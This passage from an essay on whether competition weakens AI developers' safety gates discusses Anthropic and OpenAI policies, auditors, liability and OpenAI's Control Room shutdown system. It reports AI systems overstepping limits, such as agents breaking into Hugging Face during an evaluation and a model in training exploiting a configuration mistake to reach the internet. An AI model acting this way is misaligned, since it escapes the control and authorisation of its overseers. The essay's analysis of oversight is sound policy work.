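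Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had, including filters that block requests for help with weapons, and still promises to maintain them whatever its rivals do. It had managed to introduce these alone and without too much difficulty. It turned the safeguards that looked too demanding into recommendations for the whole industry. This supports the view that easier gates will last, since the commitments that stayed unconditional were the ones that were easier to meet.

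Anthropic could also have kept its pledge by defining the later safeguards to be easy to meet. It rejected this option because easy definitions would have undermined the policy's purpose, much as a weakened specification undermines a proof.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published a year earlier, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reports that critics objected to the clause. The conditions are substantial, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them. If every developer had such a clause, each would only have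 to keep its safeguards slightly stronger than those of the least careful developer, and one careless release could lower the standard for all of them.

### The rules also got stricter

Later in 2026, the same companies stopped work that their competitors could continue. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks, according to Axios. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cites this incident and early evidence that its unreleased model Astra might reach the framework's "Critical" level for hacking ability.

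OpenAI also began rewriting its safety rules and expanded its monitoring. The new monitoring adds about 20% computing overhead, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. So OpenAI made its checks stricter even as they required more computing, which people who think friction is the main cause of loosening would not have predicted.

On 31 August Anthropic announced that it had stopped external hacking evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. On 20 September an OpenAI model in training exploited a configuration mistake to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* ("OpenAI reveals a loss-of-control scare"). Later that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release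 of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

These decisions count against the claim that competition always loosens gates. In February, Semafor summarised the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind as suggesting that no AI company could slow down alone without help from regulators. Seven months later, OpenAI slowed down on its own for 11 days.

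The pauses were short, however. A company can recover from an eleven-day delay much more easily than from a six-month one. A company with a strong lead can also wait longer than one that is falling behind, and nobody has seen how OpenAI would behave if it were behind.

OpenAI made some of the changes permanent. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* ("OpenAI introduces Control Room, a system that stops an AI model in 35 seconds") describes the new system. Every research job has its own identifier, and the software running the model must get permission from Control Room before it produces an answer. If someone has stopped the job, Control Room denies permission, and the stop takes full effect within 35 seconds.

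If Control Room breaks down, it blocks every request until it works again. OpenAI applied this rule first to research on its most advanced models and planned to extend it to the rest within days. The company also keeps looking for models started outside the system. Control Room therefore treats missing permission as a refusal, as a strict gate does, and is hard to bypass unnoticed. Any job in which a model acts as an agent also needs an approved safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the work is safe. People still judge that argument, which no proof checker can do.

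### Did incidents make the gates hold?

Both of OpenAI's pauses came after an AI system had done something its developers had not authorised, and nothing suggests that the checks had become easier to use. Intel also changed its methods after the Pentium bug, and Amazon tightened its code review after its outages. An incident draws attention to a possible loss and often forces the company responsible to pay for more of it.

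In August, OpenAI was responding to evidence about Astra's abilities as well as to incidents. Since April 2025, its framework had required adequate safeguards for a model at the Critical level, both during development and at release. That rule, written in a calmer period, gave people inside the company something to cite when the decision became expensive.

The effect of an incident can also fade. Rasmussen compares safety campaigns to a force that holds people back from the limit only while someone keeps applying it. Seventeen years after Challenger, NASA lost the shuttle Columbia after a piece of foam damaged its wing. Columbia Magazine reports that a woman at a NASA lunch told Vaughan in tears, "I can’t believe we did this again." Vaughan worked with the official investigation, whose findings were similar to hers about Challenger.

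Many incidents may not lead to a pause. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". This is an accusation in a lawsuit, and many of the 80 may have been minor. But an organisation that relies on incidents to keep its gates strict has to suffer harm first, and the incident has to be serious enough to get attention without causing damage beyond repair.

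### Rules that bind rivals too

Under a shared rule, neither company would have to fear a rival that skips the gate. Both companies now say they want something like this. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make a convincing case for safety and it has not yet matched their protections. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds.

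OpenAI's proposal of 30 November responds to the same difficulty. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards. OpenAI wants developers to show that their safeguards are good enough before they build more powerful systems. It suggests using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, as part of a common scale.

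A shared measurement would help companies see what their rivals are doing, which is enough if each is willing to wait whenever the others do. But if a company gains by moving first, someone would have to choose the threshold and punish companies that ignore it. A developer close to the threshold would also have a reason to make its model look less capable, much as Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a threshold had been crossed.

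OpenAI's proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, also defends competition because it drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. Companies can compete on products and still follow the same safety rule, as aircraft manufacturers do, but they first have to agree on what the rule requires.

Governments have so far focused on disclosure. According to Anthropic, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice are starting to require developers to create and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Disclosure makes it easier to notice when a company weakens its framework, but doesn't by itself stop the company from choosing a weak one.

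In 1997 Rasmussen estimated that American regulators typically needed six to ten years to develop detailed rules. He described how a general duty on employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards helped fill the gap. AI models change far more in six years than most factories do. A general duty adapts better, but each company has to judge what it requires. The Orange Book and Britain's defence standard show that a government may abandon a strict rule even when it can refuse to buy a product.

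### Lawsuits and outside auditors

Liability works without an agreement between rivals because it raises the share of the loss that each company bears. In the version of the example where releasing first wins new business, a company whose rival waits prefers to wait too only if skipping costs it at least £6 million more. If the rival skips, the extra cost must be at least £15 million. A lawsuit can impose costs on this scale, but only if someone can trace the harm to the company and win the case, which may take years. A company also can't pay for damage beyond what it owns, so liability deters it least from risking the largest disasters.

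Auditors can find a problem before there is any harm to sue over. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with the independent evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro reports that the evaluators can get access to unfinished models, source code, training data and OpenAI's researchers, depending on the work. OpenAI links the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls.

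Six technology companies signed that accord with President Trump on 29 September. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, so a company that broke its promises would risk embarrassment but no legal penalty. It may still have had some effect, since OpenAI chose evaluators and agreed terms with them within seven weeks.

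thezvi explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that a six-person team from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. The terms limit what the public will learn from them. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

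thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, which was access like an employee's. Anthropic has strengthened outside review in a different way. Anthropic (2026) gives its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, the power to request an external review of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

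These arrangements let outsiders examine a decision and describe what they find. An auditor who could stop a release would be closer to a strict gate, but the company would then have a stronger reason to choose a lenient auditor. Much of the audit of a formal gate could take little human effort, because computers can recheck the proofs while the auditor concentrates on the specification and the list of exemptions.

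### Who has to show what

It was 36°F on the morning of the Challenger launch, and engineers at the booster's manufacturer had advised against launching below 53°F. NASA's managers went ahead because the engineers didn't have enough data to persuade them that the flight was unsafe. If the managers had needed to show that the booster's seals would hold at 36°F, the same lack of data would have stopped the launch.

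OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, moves towards putting the burden of proof on developers who want to proceed. It argues that they should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It describes full safety cases as a long-term aim, because AI is harder to predict than an aircraft or a nuclear plant. IT之家 reports that OpenAI accepts that the process will slow its releases.

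This rule matters most when the evidence is unclear. When Anthropic could not show that the biological risk from its models was low, it introduced the stricter safeguards without waiting for proof that the risk was high. But the company that writes a safety case usually also decides whether to accept it, and managers who want to release a model may find a weak argument convincing.

A proof checker removes that temptation for whatever the specification covers. Pressure then shifts to the people who can shorten the specification or exempt an urgent product. An organisation can make those decisions harder to hide by requiring a named person to approve each exemption, setting an expiry date for it and showing the list to an outside auditor. These measures don't reduce the pressure to release before a rival does, but they require a manager who gives in to it to record the decision.
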